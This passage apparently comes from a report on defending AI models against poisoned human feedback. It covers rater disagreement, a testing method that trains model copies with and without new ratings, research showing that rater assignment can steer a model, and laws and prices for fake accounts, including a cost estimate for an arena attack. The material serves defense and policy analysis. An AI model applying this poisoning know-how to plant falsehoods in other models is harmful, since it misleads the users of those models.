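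Auditors would also have to expect honest raters to disagree. In the BlenderBot data, paid workers approved of 90% of the responses that users liked, but also 53% of those that users had marked as nonsensical. Waiting before using ratings gives the developer time to ban fake accounts and discard their ratings, but it would be impractical for a product like Cursor, which updates its model every five hours.

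Developers can also test the trained model. General tests can miss planted falsehoods, as Hillel and colleagues' test did. It would be better to train one copy with the new ratings and one without, then ask both about the subjects that people had rated. The first copy should learn from the new ratings mixed with the usual data, because some poisoned examples look harmless on their own. This method takes more computing time but excludes nobody, and it works just as well against hired people as against fake accounts because it measures the ratings' effect on the model, regardless of who gave them.

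Choosing trusted raters creates its own risk. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) shows that whoever decides which person rates which item can steer a model even if everyone answers honestly. In one experiment, 104 people each judged three chatbot responses. When the researchers used people's past answers to decide who judged what, the trained model flagged 72% of new responses as unsafe, compared with 16% under a neutral assignment. With a different split of the data, the share rose only from 0% to 5%. In a separate task on road hazards, fixing some assignments by a neutral rule reduced the effect without giving anyone more work.

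### Laws against the sellers

Governments can raise the price of accounts by making phone numbers harder to get, for example by requiring photo ID, which the University of Cambridge team links to high prices in Japan and Australia. If codes from every country cost $4.93, as Japan's do, the middle estimate for an arena attack would rise to about $49,000. But one country's rules do little unless the site also rejects foreign numbers, which would shut out honest visitors from abroad. Photo ID rules also make it harder for people without documents to get a phone, and for anyone to get one anonymously.

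Russian numbers disappeared from the market after Russia banned third-party registrations, which is the clearest evidence that a law can reduce supply. However, vendors operating from Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. The UK passed Europe's first law against SIM farms in April 2025, but British numbers are still on sale.

The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on fake reviews, in force since October 2024, bans buying and selling fake reviews, as well as fake followers and views that people knowingly buy to exaggerate their influence for commercial purposes. It probably doesn't cover private thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, because it defines a consumer review as something published. There is little sign that the rule has made fake reviews more expensive. The prices in Amazon's lawsuits were lower in 2026 than in 2023, although they came from different brokers.

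Since 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks from fake accounts. The law is unlikely to be the main reason removal rates rise in the NATO team's later results. TikTok, which is subject to these rules, removed the smallest share of fake accounts in 2025, while VKontakte, which is not, removed the largest.
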